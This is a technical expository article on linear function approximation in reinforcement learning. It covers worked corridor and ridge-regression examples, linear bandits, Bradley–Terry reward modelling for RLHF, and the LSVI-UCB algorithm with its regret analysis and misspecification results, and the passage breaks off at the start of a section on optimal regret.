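# Linear utility and value functions in reinforcement learning: provable exploration and the limits for human feedback

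## What it means for a reward, a value or a utility to be linear

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Theorists study how much experience the agent needs before its behaviour is provably close to the best possible. They have a fairly complete answer for small environments. For large ones the answer depends on assumptions, most commonly that some quantity is linear, meaning that it equals a weighted sum of known features. The quantity may be the reward, the long-run value of an action, or the utility that a person attaches to an outcome. Most proofs that an algorithm can explore a large environment efficiently rely on some form of linearity. So does much of the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers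 train a language model on people's comparisons of its answers.

### A corridor with three cells

A corridor has three cells, A, B and C, from left to right. In each episode, an agent starts in A and makes three moves, each left or right. If it moves left from A, it hits the wall, stays in A and receives a reward of 0.1. If it moves right from C, it hits the other wall, stays in C and receives a reward of 1. All other moves give a reward of 0.

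The cell is the state, the move is the action, and the number of moves in an episode is the horizon H, here 3. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state and step. Together these form a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action alone determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives the usual definitions of value. The value function V of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from a given state and step until the end of the episode. The function Q is the same total when the agent takes a given action now and follows the policy afterwards. V⋆ and Q⋆ are these functions under the best policy. They satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, a recursion in which Q⋆ is the immediate reward plus the expected V⋆ of the next state, and V⋆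 is the largest Q⋆ among the available actions.

We can solve the recursion for the corridor by hand, working backwards from the last move. With two moves left, the most reward the agent can collect is 0.2 from A (left twice) and 1 from B (right twice). So at the start Q⋆(A, left) = 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, while Q⋆(A, right) = 0 + 1 = 1. The best policy goes right every time, although the first two moves give no reward. Regret is the value an agent loses by not following the best policy, added up over episodes. An agent that always goes left loses 0.7 per episode, so its regret over 100 episodes is 70.

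An agent that does not know the corridor has to discover all this, which is the problem of exploration. If it only repeats whatever has earned the most reward so far, it may stay at the left wall forever. Moving at random works here, since one episode in eight goes right three times. But in a corridor of thirty cells with thirty moves, a random agent collects the large reward about once in a billion episodes. Chaudhry and Ren make the same point with a maze in *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, their notes on a lecture by Sham Kakade. They credit Kearns and Singh (1998) with the first proof that a cleverer agent needs only polynomially many samples. That agent learns one region of the environment well and then plans a route out of it, treating unexplored regions as promising.

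The number of episodes these guarantees require grows with the number of states and actions. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) gives roughly SAH³/ε² as the best possible number of episodes for finding a policy within ε of the optimum, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. SA is 6 for the corridor, but it is astronomically large for Go or a robot with a camera. Lattimore's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning Theory*, point out that in such problems the learner may never meet the same state twice. A better algorithm cannot remove the dependence on SA, because the lower bound holds for every algorithm. The learner needs some structure in the problem that lets it use what it learned in the states it has seen in those it has not.

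### Linear in chosen features

A feature map φ supplies that structure. It turns each pair of a state and an action into a vector of d numbers, and a function f is linear in φ if there are weights θ with

f(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a).

The learner knows φ and has to find θ. The function need not be linear in the original variables. For example, the utility x − x²/2 rises to 1/2 at x = 1 and falls back to zero at x = 2, but it is linear in the features (x, x²), with weights 1 and −1/2. Control engineers use the same device in the linear-quadratic problem, where a system moves linearly and costs are quadratic. The value function is then quadratic, so it is linear once the features include squares and products, as Brantley and Kakade note in their Harvard course slides, *RL with Linear Features*. RL Theory's *Function Approximation*, a set of lecture notes, traces the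 idea to a 1963 paper in which Bellman, Kalaba and Kotkin approximated optimal value functions by polynomials.

Every problem is linear under some feature map. Q⋆ itself could be the only feature, with weight 1, but writing it down would require already knowing Q⋆. The substantive assumption is therefore that a particular feature map, known in advance and with reasonably small dimension d, is good enough.

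It also matters a great deal which quantity is linear. Researchers use the word for at least five different assumptions:

| What is linear | Formula |
|---|---|
| Reward | r(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a) |
| Transitions | probability of s′ after (s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀμ(s′), with μ unknown |
| Optimal value function | Q⋆(s, a) = wᵀφ(s, a) |
| Every policy's value function | Q(s, a) = wᵀφ(s, a), with a different w for each policy |
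| Human utility over responses | u(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), for prompt x and response y |

The weights may change from step to step of an episode. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that in a linear MDP, where rewards and transitions are both linear in the same features, every policy's Q is also linear. Q⋆, the Q of the best policy, is therefore linear too. The reverse implications do not hold. *Sample and Oracle Efficient Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Linearly-Realizable Value Functions*, which assumes linearity for every policy, describes its setting as strictly more general than linear MDPs. Another condition, Bellman completeness, requires one step of value iteration to turn every linear function into another linear function.

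A linear reward does not by itself guarantee any of this. Suppose the corridor has two features, one that equals 1 only for a move left from A and another that equals 1 only for a move right from C. The reward is then exactly linear, with weights 0.1 and 1. But a move right from A has features (0, 0), so every linear function assigns it the value 0, while its true value at the start of the episode is 1. The value can also be linear when the reward is not. If Q⋆ is the only feature, the two opening moves have features 0.3 and 1 and rewards 0.1 and 0, and no single weight produces both rewards.

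In decision theory, expected utility is linear in the probabilities of outcomes, whatever the shape of the utility function. This property is different from each of the linearity assumptions above.

### Ridge regression and the ellipsoid

Much of the appeal of linearity is statistical. Suppose the learner has tried n actions with feature vectors φ₁, …, φₙ and has seen noisy rewards y₁, …, yₙ whose means are θ⋆ᵀφᵢ, where θ⋆ is the true weight vector. Ridge regression picks the θ that minimizes

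Σ(yᵢ − θᵀφᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖².

The second term, with λ > 0, pulls the weights towards zero, and it keeps the answer unique even when the data leave some directions of feature space untouched. The minimizer has a closed form:

θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σφᵢyᵢ, with Λ = λI + Σφᵢφᵢᵀ.

The d × d matrix Λ shows where the data lie and how far to trust a prediction. For an action with features φ, the uncertainty is √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which is small along directions the learner has sampled often and large elsewhere. Jin and colleagues interpret 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of observations so far in the direction φ.

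Let λ = 1 and d = 2, and suppose the learner has tried the action with features (1, 0) nine times, with an average reward of 0.5. Then Λ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and θ̂ = (0.45, 0). The estimate is 0.45 and not 0.5 because of the pull towards zero. For three possible actions this gives:

| Features | Estimated reward | Uncertainty | Estimate plus uncertainty | Estimate minus uncertainty |
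|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.27 | 0.82 | 1.09 | −0.55 |

The learner has never tried (0.6, 0.8), but it has an estimate for it and can measure how uncertain that estimate is. The uncertainty is high because most of the vector points along the unsampled axis. A tenth observation of (1, 0) would leave the uncertainty at 0.82, while a single observation of (0, 1) would cut it to 0.60.

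To turn this measure into a guarantee one has to multiply it by a suitable number β. The true weights should lie in the set of all θ with (θ − θ̂)ᵀΛ(θ − θ̂) ≤ β², which is an ellipsoid centred on the estimate, narrow where data are plentiful. If they do, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the error of every prediction by β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). In 2011 Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the ellipsoid contains θ⋆ at all times t simultaneously if

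β = R√(d log((1 + tL²/λ)/δ)) + √λ·M,

where R measures the noise, L bounds the length of the feature vectors and M bounds the length of θ⋆. The difficult part of the proof is that the learner chooses its actions in the light of earlier rewards, so the observations are not independent. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list several earlier papers that went wrong by overlooking this. The size of β matters in practice as well. In their simulation of a two-dimensional problem over 10,000 rounds, the same kind of algorithm had far lower regret with the new, smaller ellipsoid than with an older one.

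### One-step problems

When the horizon is 1, there are no transitions, and a problem with a linear reward is a linear bandit. The standard algorithm is optimistic. In each round it takes the action with the largest upper estimate, θ̂ᵀφ + β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). With β = 1 in the example above, that is (0.6, 0.8), the action most likely to be much better than its estimated reward. A pessimistic algorithm, which suits a learner limited to recorded data, ranks actions by the lower estimate and picks (1, 0).

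Chaudhry and Ren reproduce the argument that optimism works for linear bandits. Let w be the uncertainty of the action chosen in some round. As long as the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the upper estimate of the chosen action is at least as high as the reward of the best action, and it exceeds the chosen action's true reward by at most 2βw. The regret in that round is therefore at most 2βw, so it can be large only when the learner tries an action it is very uncertain about, and such a try also teaches it a lot. Each round multiplies the determinant of Λ by exactly 1 + w². In the example, another try of (0, 1), where w = 1, would raise the determinant from 10 to 20, while another try of (1, 0) would raise it only to 11. But if feature vectors have bounded length, the determinant's logarithm grows by at most about d log T over T rounds, so large uncertainties must be rare. Summing over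 rounds gives a regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

The number of actions does not appear in that bound because the learner has only d weights to estimate, whether it chooses among a million advertisements or infinitely many dosages.

The argument fails for longer horizons because the regression target is no longer fixed. In a bandit the target is the reward, but in an MDP it is the reward plus the value of the next state, which the learner has to estimate. Brantley and Kakade warn against relying on the intuition from ordinary regression that a linear target in d dimensions needs only about d samples. The distinctions between kinds of linearity matter in reinforcement learning because, even if Q⋆ is linear, the target built from an imperfect estimate may not be, and without completeness the resulting errors can grow exponentially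 with H. Jin and colleagues likewise note that naively adapting a linear bandit algorithm to a linear MDP gives regret exponential in H.

### Tables and neural networks

Under the stronger assumptions, guarantees for long horizons also depend on d and H, not on the number of states. These assumptions include the older theory as a special case. If every state–action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, then any function is linear, with d = SA. The corridor would need six features. Λ is then diagonal, each diagonal entry is λ plus the number of visits to that pair, and the uncertainty of a pair visited n times is 1/√(λ + n). Nine visits with λ = 1 give 0.32, as before. The elliptical measure therefore extends visit counting to problems where the same pair is never visited twice.

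Linearity helps when a few features describe many states, but not for a table, where d is as large as the table itself. In a simple case from RL Theory, the state–action pairs fall into d groups, and all pairs in a group lead to the same distribution over next states. The transitions are then linear in d features, each indicating membership in one group. RL Theory also argues that the linear case is a sensible starting point for people mainly interested in neural networks. There is some hope that an algorithm will extend to nonlinear functions if it works with any feature map, but less reason for hope if it works only because of delicate properties of the features.

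Neural networks also offer a more direct reason, because the last layer of a network that outputs a single number is usually a weighted sum of the activations below it. If the lower layers are frozen, the network is exactly linear in the last layer's weights, with the frozen layers as φ. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), developers typically build a reward model, the network that scores responses during RLHF, by adding one linear layer with a scalar output to the fine-tuned language model. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists the resulting feature dimensions as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 8,192 for LLaMA 70B and 12,288 for GPT-3. These values of d are large by the standards of bandit theory but tiny compared with the number of possible texts.

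### Utility inferred from comparisons

In RLHF the prompt plays the part of the state and the whole response that of the action, so that many analyses treat the problem as a bandit with horizon 1. What is missing is the reward. People find it hard to give a response a consistent score and much easier to say which of two they prefer. The usual link between such choices and an underlying utility is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring response y to response y′ a logistic function of the difference in reward:

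P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))).

A reward gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference.

If r is linear, the difference in reward is θᵀ(φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)), and estimating θ becomes logistic regression on feature differences. Unlike in the earlier setting, there is no closed-form solution, so one has to maximize the likelihood numerically, and whether a direction is well sampled depends on the feature differences between the responses that people compared. As Liu and colleagues stress, comparisons reveal only relative rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response would change no preference, and a feature that depends on the prompt alone cancels out of every comparison, so no amount of data can determine its weight.

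Much of the later theory follows the setup in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023). The paper assumes that the true human reward is linear in a known, fixed feature map φ, obtained by removing the last layer of a pre-trained language model. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) calls the linear reward a "widely used" assumption, and *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) defends it as a natural approximation when developers train only the final layer.

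Developers often train the features φ as well as the weights. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the makers of their example, OpenAI's InstructGPT, could also adjust φ while fitting the reward. Zhu and colleagues hold φ fixed to simplify the analysis. Liu and colleagues describe end-to-end training, which trains the features together with the weights, as common in modern systems. Freezing the layers makes the model linear, but the person's actual utility may still not be a weighted sum of the model's features. Steier similarly warns that applying a linear MDP bound to arbitrary features from a deep network violates the bound's assumptions and may lead to misplaced confidence. The survey recommends fitting value functions by ridge regression, measuring how badly they violate the Bellman equation on held-out transitions, and checking whether the violation grows with the horizon.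 If it does, the features are too poor for a linear fit.

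## Optimistic least-squares value iteration in linear MDPs

The bandit argument extends to long horizons if the regression target stays linear in the features even when the learner builds it from its own imperfect estimates. A linear MDP guarantees this. Jin and colleagues used this property to prove the first guarantee for exploration with linear features that needs only polynomial samples and computing time and no simulator. Their algorithm, least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds (LSVI-UCB), runs one ridge regression for each step of the episode, from last to first, and adds an uncertainty bonus each time. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) still presents the algorithm and its regret theorem as the standard result for this setting.

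### What a linear MDP assumes

In a linear MDP, for every step h,

P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀμ_h(s′) and r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ_h.

The learner knows φ, whose vectors have length at most 1. It does not know the d-dimensional vector θ_h or the d signed measures that make up μ_h. A signed measure gives each set of states a weight, which can be negative. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values lie between 0 and H.

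The definition is easiest to picture when the features are non-negative and sum to 1. The d components of μ_h can then be probability distributions over next states, with φ(s, a) giving their mixing weights. If φ(s, a) = (0.7, 0.3), the next state comes from the first distribution with probability 0.7 and from the second with probability 0.3.

The corridor of the previous section is a linear MDP with five features, if we ignore the limit on the length of feature vectors. Three features indicate whether a move leads to A, B or C, and the other two whether it hits the left or the right wall. The first three components of μ each put weight 1 on the corresponding cell, the last two are zero, and θ = (0, 0, 0, 0.1, 1). The two wall features were enough to make the reward linear, but not the transitions. Probabilities sum to 1, so φ(s, a)ᵀμ_h(S) = 1 for every state-action pair, where μ_h(S) is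 the total weight over all states. With only the wall features, a move that hits neither wall would have features (0, 0), and its transition probabilities would sum to 0. As Jin and colleagues note, the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 confines all the feature vectors of a linear MDP to a hyperplane.

Every policy's Q is linear in a linear MDP, and the proof is short. Let V be any bounded function of the next state. Then

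E[V(s′) | s, a] = ∫ V(s′) φ(s, a)ᵀdμ_h(s′) = φ(s, a)ᵀ ∫ V dμ_h,

because φ(s, a) does not depend on s′ and comes out of the integral. For a policy π, the Bellman equation gives Q_h as the immediate reward plus the expectation of the policy's next value function V_{h+1}. Both terms are linear in φ, so

Q_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀw_h, with w_h = θ_h + ∫ V_{h+1} dμ_h.

In the corridor, V⋆ with two moves remaining is 0.2 in A, 1 in B and 2 in C. The weights of Q⋆ at the first move are therefore (0.2, 1, 2, 0.1, 1). Moving left from A hits the left wall and keeps the agent in A, so its value is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Moving right leads to B and has value 1, as we found before.

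V itself does not have to be linear. The analysis of LSVI-UCB depends on this property, which Jamieson calls universal linearity in the lecture slides *Linear MDPs and Online RL*.

The analysis also needs the weights w_h to have moderate length. Jin and colleagues assume that θ_h and μ_h(S) have length at most √d and conclude that w_h has length at most 2H√d. The condition on μ_h(S) is too weak for signed measures, because positive and negative weight can cancel in the total. A component with weight +100 on one state and −100 on another has total weight 0, but it can contribute as much as 100H to w_h. *Exploration with linear function approximation* (Krishnamurthy, 2022) gives a strong enough condition, which is that the vector ∫ f dμ_h has length at most √d for every function f with values between −1 and 1. A table with one feature per state–action pair satisfies this condition, since each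 of the vector's d = SA components is an average of f.

### Learning with a simulator

Yang and Wang (2019) had studied the same transition model earlier that year in *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features*, but for a learner with a simulator that samples a next state for any state and action the learner chooses. They discounted rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the horizon. Their model has S × d unknown parameters, one for each pair of next state and feature, but the number of samples their algorithms need does not depend on S.

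Yang and Wang's basic algorithm picks d representative state–action pairs, samples next states from each with the simulator, averages the estimated values of those states, and solves d linear equations for the weights. It needs roughly d/((1 − γ)⁷ε²) samples. A refined version assumes a small set of "anchor" pairs such that every other feature vector is a weighted average of theirs. It needs roughly d/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, which they showed to be the best possible up to logarithmic factors. At γ = 0.99, the smaller exponent reduces the bound by a factor of 10⁸.

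A simulator removes most of the difficulty of exploration. In the corridor, it lets a learner find out at once what happens after a move right from C, without having to get to C first. Jin and colleagues mention two other results close to theirs. A follow-up by Yang and Wang does handle exploration but assumes that a relatively small matrix determines the transitions. An algorithm called Olive, from 2017, needs only polynomially many samples in a linear MDP but is not computationally efficient in general.

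### LSVI-UCB line by line

Let φ_h^i be the feature vector of the action that the agent took at step h of episode i, r_h^i the reward it received, and s_{h+1}^i the state it reached. At the start of episode k the algorithm sets Q_{H+1} = 0 and works backwards. For h = H, H − 1, …, 1 it computes

1. Λ_h = λI + Σ φ_h^i(φ_h^i)ᵀ,
2. w_h = Λ_h⁻¹ Σ φ_h^i [r_h^i + max_a Q_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i, a)],
3. Q_h(s, a) = min{ w_hᵀφ(s, a) + β√(φ(s, a)ᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ(s, a)), H },

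where the sums run over all earlier episodes i < k. The agent then plays the episode, and at each step h it takes the action with the largest Q_h in its current state.

Line 1 records which feature directions the agent has tried at step h. Each step has its own matrix because the transition law may change during the episode. Line 2 is ridge regression, where the target is the reward the agent received plus its estimate of the best value available from the state it reached. That estimate changes between episodes, so the algorithm recomputes the targets of all old transitions each episode. Line 3 adds the bonus, β times the uncertainty from the previous section. It also caps the result at H, because no true value is larger and the bonuses would otherwise accumulate over the steps.

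The agent explores without any randomness in the algorithm because the bonus of a later step enters the regression targets of the earlier steps. A two-step problem with β = 1 and λ = 1 shows this. Suppose the agent has played nine episodes and at the second step always took an action with features (1, 0), for an average reward of 0.5. From the table in the previous section, the second-step values are 0.77 for (1, 0) and 1.09 for the untried (0.6, 0.8). At the first step the agent can go left or right, and each direction has its own feature. Left gives no reward and leads to a state where both actions are available. Right gives a reward of 0.2 and leads to a state where only (1, 0) is available. The agent has gone left four times and right five times.

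| First move | Target without second-step bonus | Resulting Q₁ | Target with second-step bonus | Resulting Q₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 + 0.45 = 0.45 | 0.81 | 0 + 1.09 = 1.09 | 1.32 |
| Right | 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.2 + 0.77 = 0.97 | 1.21 |

LSVI-UCB goes left, giving up a guaranteed reward of 0.2 to reach a state where it can try something new. An agent with a bonus only on its immediate choice would go right and take the reward.

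### Why ordinary concentration fails

The transition law of a linear MDP can have infinitely many free parameters, because μ_h may assign a separate weight to each of infinitely many states. Jin and colleagues point out that no algorithm can then learn the law accurately from a finite sample. LSVI-UCB needs only the expectations of its own value functions V_{h+1}(s) = max_a Q_{h+1}(s, a) under this law, and by universal linearity each such expectation depends on d numbers. The regression on line 2 estimates those numbers without estimating μ_h.

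If V_{h+1} were fixed before the agent saw any data, the ellipsoid theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári would apply directly. The targets would equal a linear function of the features plus noise of size at most about H, and β of order H√d would be large enough.

But V_{h+1} is not fixed. The algorithm computes it from the data of steps h + 1 to H, which include the states s_{h+1}^i at which line 2 evaluates it. As an extreme example, suppose an action leads to a uniformly random state among a billion, and the agent has seen 100 outcomes. A function that equals H on the states the agent saw and 0 everywhere else has a sample average of H, but its true expectation is below H/10⁶. A learner free to choose any function after seeing the data could make errors this large, and more data would not reliably help.

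LSVI-UCB cannot choose any function. Each of its value functions has the form

V(s) = min{ max_a [wᵀφ(s, a) + β√(φ(s, a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s, a))], H },

so once β is fixed a vector w and a d × d matrix Λ determine it completely. Jin and colleagues bound the error for all functions of this form at once. They cover the class with a finite set of functions such that every member of the class lies within a small distance ε of one in the set. If w has length at most L, the logarithm of the number of functions required is at most

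d log(1 + 4L/ε) + d² log(1 + 8√d β²/(λε²)).

The first term comes from w, and the second, usually much larger, comes from Λ. The proof then applies the theorem for fixed functions to every function in the finite set, dividing the permitted probability of failure among them. The squared radius of the ellipsoid depends on each function's share of that probability only through its logarithm, so it grows from about H²d to about H²d². Setting ε to dH/k in episode k makes the rounding error negligible.

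β must be of order Hd instead of H√d. Krishnamurthy attributes the extra factor of √d to a union bound over about exp(d²) possible value functions. For d = 10, this factor makes the bonus about three times as large. The theorem sets λ = 1 and β = c·dH√(log(2dT/p)), where T = HK is the total number of steps in K episodes, p is the permitted probability of failure, and c is a constant that Jin and colleagues do not specify.

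### Optimism and the sum of the bonuses

Write u = √(φ(s, a)ᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ(s, a)) for the uncertainty. With this β, the following holds with high probability for all episodes, steps, states and actions simultaneously:

| w_hᵀφ(s, a) − (r_h(s, a) + E[V_{h+1}(s′) | s, a]) | ≤ βu.

The regression therefore approximates one step of value iteration with an error no larger than the bonus. Backward induction then shows that Q_h is never below Q⋆_h. Both are zero after the last step. If V_{h+1} is at least V⋆_{h+1} in every state, then the regression estimate plus the bonus is at least r_h + E[V_{h+1}], which is at least r_h + E[V⋆_{h+1}] = Q⋆_h. Capping this sum at H preserves the bound because Q⋆_h never exceeds H.

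Jamieson explains why this argument would fail if we assumed only Bellman completeness. Completeness covers value iteration on linear functions, but LSVI-UCB applies it to a linear function plus a bonus that is the square root of a quadratic. The argument needs the expectation of that sum to be linear in φ, which universal linearity ensures and completeness does not.

The rest of the proof resembles the one for bandits. Because of optimism, the loss in an episode is at most the estimated value of the starting state minus the true value of the policy the agent plays. At each step, Q_h exceeds r_h + E[V_{h+1}] by at most 2βu, with βu from the regression error and βu from the bonus. Summing over the episode's steps bounds the loss by the sum of the 2βu terms plus a mean-zero random term, which arises because the agent reaches one particular next state rather than the average over possible next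 states. Over all episodes, the random terms add up to at most 2H√(T log(2dT/p)).

The sum of the uncertainties is small for the same reason as in a bandit, namely that the determinant of Λ_h can grow only so much. For each step h, the squares u² sum to at most 2d log(2dT/p) over K episodes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the u themselves sum to at most about √(dK), up to logarithms. Multiplying by the H steps and by β, which is of order dH, gives

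dH · H · √(dK) = √(d³H⁴K) = √(d³H³T).

Jin and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that with probability at least 1 − p, the regret of LSVI-UCB is Õ(√(d³H³T)), where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The bound does not depend on the number of states or actions. The next section covers later algorithms with lower regret bounds.

### How much data and computation it takes

The regret bound also limits the number of episodes needed to find a good policy. Averaged over K episodes, the loss per episode is at most about √(d³H⁴/K), which falls to ε once K reaches d³H⁴/ε². If all episodes start in the same state, the learner can then pick one of its K policies at random, and with constant probability that policy is within about ε of the best. Jin and colleagues give the number of samples as Õ(d³H⁴/ε²) and the number of episodes as d³H³/ε². Their regret bound only guarantees this result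 after H times as many episodes, so the samples in their count must be whole episodes.

The table shows orders of magnitude for a small problem with ten features, ten steps, ten actions and ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the largest possible total reward. It leaves out all constants and logarithms.

| Quantity | Order | For d = H = A = 10, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes before the regret bound is below the trivial bound HK | d³H² | 10⁵ |
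| Episodes to find a policy within ε | d³H⁴/ε² | 10⁹ |
| Computing time for that many episodes | d²AKT | 10²² operations |
| Memory for that many episodes | d²H + dAT | 10¹² numbers |

A billion episodes is a lot for a problem with so few features, but the figure comes from an upper bound that covers even the worst linear MDP. The algorithm may need far fewer episodes on a particular one.

The computing time grows with the square of the number of episodes. For each step h of each new episode, line 2 needs the largest Q_{h+1} at every state the agent reached at step h+1 in earlier episodes, which requires evaluating a d × d quadratic form for A actions at up to K states. Vial, Parulekar and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes*, criticise the algorithm because its memory and time per episode grow without limit as K grows. One remedy is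 to update less often. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (2021) compares LSVI-UCB in simulations with two variants, one that updates its policy in batches and one that updates it only rarely. The average regret of all three fell at a similar rate, roughly as 1/√T.

The √T growth of the bound is also pessimistic for problems in which mistakes are never tiny. Let Δ be the smallest positive amount by which any action falls short of the best action in the same state and step. In the corridor Δ is 0.1, the loss from moving right from A on the last move. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by He and colleagues that the expected regret of LSVI-UCB is Õ(d³H⁵/Δ), which grows logarithmically with the number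 of episodes. But with d = H = 10 and Δ = 0.1 this bound is again about 10⁹, so it improves on the ordinary bound √(d³H⁴K) only once K exceeds about 10¹¹. The gap-dependent result also requires Δ to be positive, and with infinitely many states the gaps can come arbitrarily close to zero.

### When the process is only nearly linear

Real transition probabilities are unlikely to be exactly linear in features that someone chose in advance. Jin and colleagues therefore also analyse processes within ζ of a linear MDP. They require that some θ_h and μ_h satisfy, for every state and action,

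|r_h(s, a) − φ(s, a)ᵀθ_h| ≤ ζ and ‖P_h(· | s, a) − φ(s, a)ᵀμ_h‖_TV ≤ ζ.

The second distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two laws assign to the same event. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* constructs such a process for its experiments. The process follows the linear law except that, with probability at most ζ, it jumps to a particular state. Both the probability and the state depend on the action.

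In this setting LSVI-UCB has regret

Õ(√(d³H³T) + ζdHT).

The second term is ζdH² per episode, and it does not shrink with more data. With ζ = 0.01 and d = H = 10, it equals 10, which is also the maximum total reward of an episode. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing in this case, even though every probability in the linear model is within one percentage point of the true value. In general, ζ has to be well below 1/(dH) before the theorem guarantees anything.

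Much of this loss comes from the way errors combine in the regression. Random noise averages out as data accumulate, but the errors of a wrong model can all point in the same unfavourable direction. If each target is off by up to B, Jin and colleagues show that the prediction for an action with uncertainty u can be off by as much as B√(dk)·u after k episodes. Here B is about Hζ. The uncertainty of a direction that the agent tries regularly falls like 1/√k, which exactly offsets the √k, so the error stays constant. To remain nearly optimistic in spite of it, the algorithm has to add a growing term to β:

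β_k = c(d√(log(2dT/p)) + ζ√(kd))H.

When we sum these larger bonuses as before, the extra term adds about ζdH per step, or ζdH² per episode. The formula also requires ζ, which the user rarely knows.

Vial and colleagues removed this requirement and reduced the loss per episode to about √d·H²ζ. Ignoring constants and logarithms again, the loss in the example falls from 10 to 3.2, which is still a third of the range, but the guarantee is no longer vacuous. A bandit illustrates the idea. Once the uncertainty about the available actions has fallen below ζ, which takes about 1/ζ² tries, further exploration is useless because the remaining error comes from the model. A learner that does not know ζ cannot tell when to stop. Vial and colleagues therefore run a sequence of learners with thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each learner explores until the uncertainty is below its threshold, discards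 the actions that look clearly worse than the best, and passes the rest to the next learner. The learners with very fine thresholds explore too much, but they choose only among actions that are almost equally good, so their mistakes lose little reward. If the user also sets a fixed error tolerance, the memory and time per episode stay bounded however long the algorithm runs.

Requiring the model to be accurate for every state and action is also demanding. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) relaxes this condition with an algorithm called Robust-LSVI, which requires the error to be small only on average. The bound on the loss per episode remains of order ζdH².

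### When linear transitions are necessary

Linearity of the transitions is a strong assumption, and Jin and colleagues partly answer whether a proof of this kind could do without it in their Proposition 5.1. Suppose that, for every linear function Q and every policy π, the immediate reward plus the expected Q of the next state and the action that π picks there is again linear in φ. Then the transitions must be linear in φ. The proposition assumes finitely many states and, in each state, at least two actions with different features.

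The proof shows that the transition probabilities are linear in φ, one next state at a time. It fixes a state s₀ and two actions there with different features, so some linear function Q₀ is exactly 1 higher for one action than for the other. It then compares two policies that agree everywhere except in s₀, where the first picks the action with the higher Q₀ and the second picks the other. For each policy, it computes the reward plus the expected Q₀ at the next state, and subtracts the second result from the first. The rewards cancel, and so do the terms for every next state except s₀, where Q₀ differs by 1. The difference is therefore P_h(s₀ | s, a), the probability of moving to s₀. Both results are linear in φ, so this probability is too, and the same argument works for any choice of s₀.

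The condition on the actions cannot be dropped. Suppose the only feature equals 1 for every state and action, and the reward is the same everywhere. Then the linear functions are the constants, and a step of value iteration turns a constant into a constant, whatever the transitions are. Every policy's Q-function is also constant, and therefore linear. But the transitions are linear in this feature only if every action in every state leads to the same distribution over next states. Yang and Wang state a similar equivalence between linear transitions and zero Bellman error without a condition on the actions, and this example contradicts it as stated.

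Proposition 5.1 also covers every linear function and every policy, which is more than LSVI-UCB needs. The proof for LSVI-UCB requires expectations to be linear only for value functions of the form the algorithm produces, with a bonus and a cap. Jin and colleagues suggest that this may be a usefully weaker assumption when the features have additional structure. Krishnamurthy confirms that it is strictly weaker than a linear MDP but still considers it somewhat strong because it excludes the linear-quadratic problem, whose optimal value function is linear in suitable features. When only the optimal value function is linear, the lower bounds are severe.

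## Reaching the best possible regret

LSVI-UCB's regret bound of √(d³H³T) can be improved. In 2021, Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári constructed linear MDPs on which every algorithm has regret of order at least dH√T, where T = HK is the number of steps in K episodes. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Hu, Chen and Huang, 2022) attributes the difficulty of these examples to sparse rewards and a large set of actions that are hard to tell apart.

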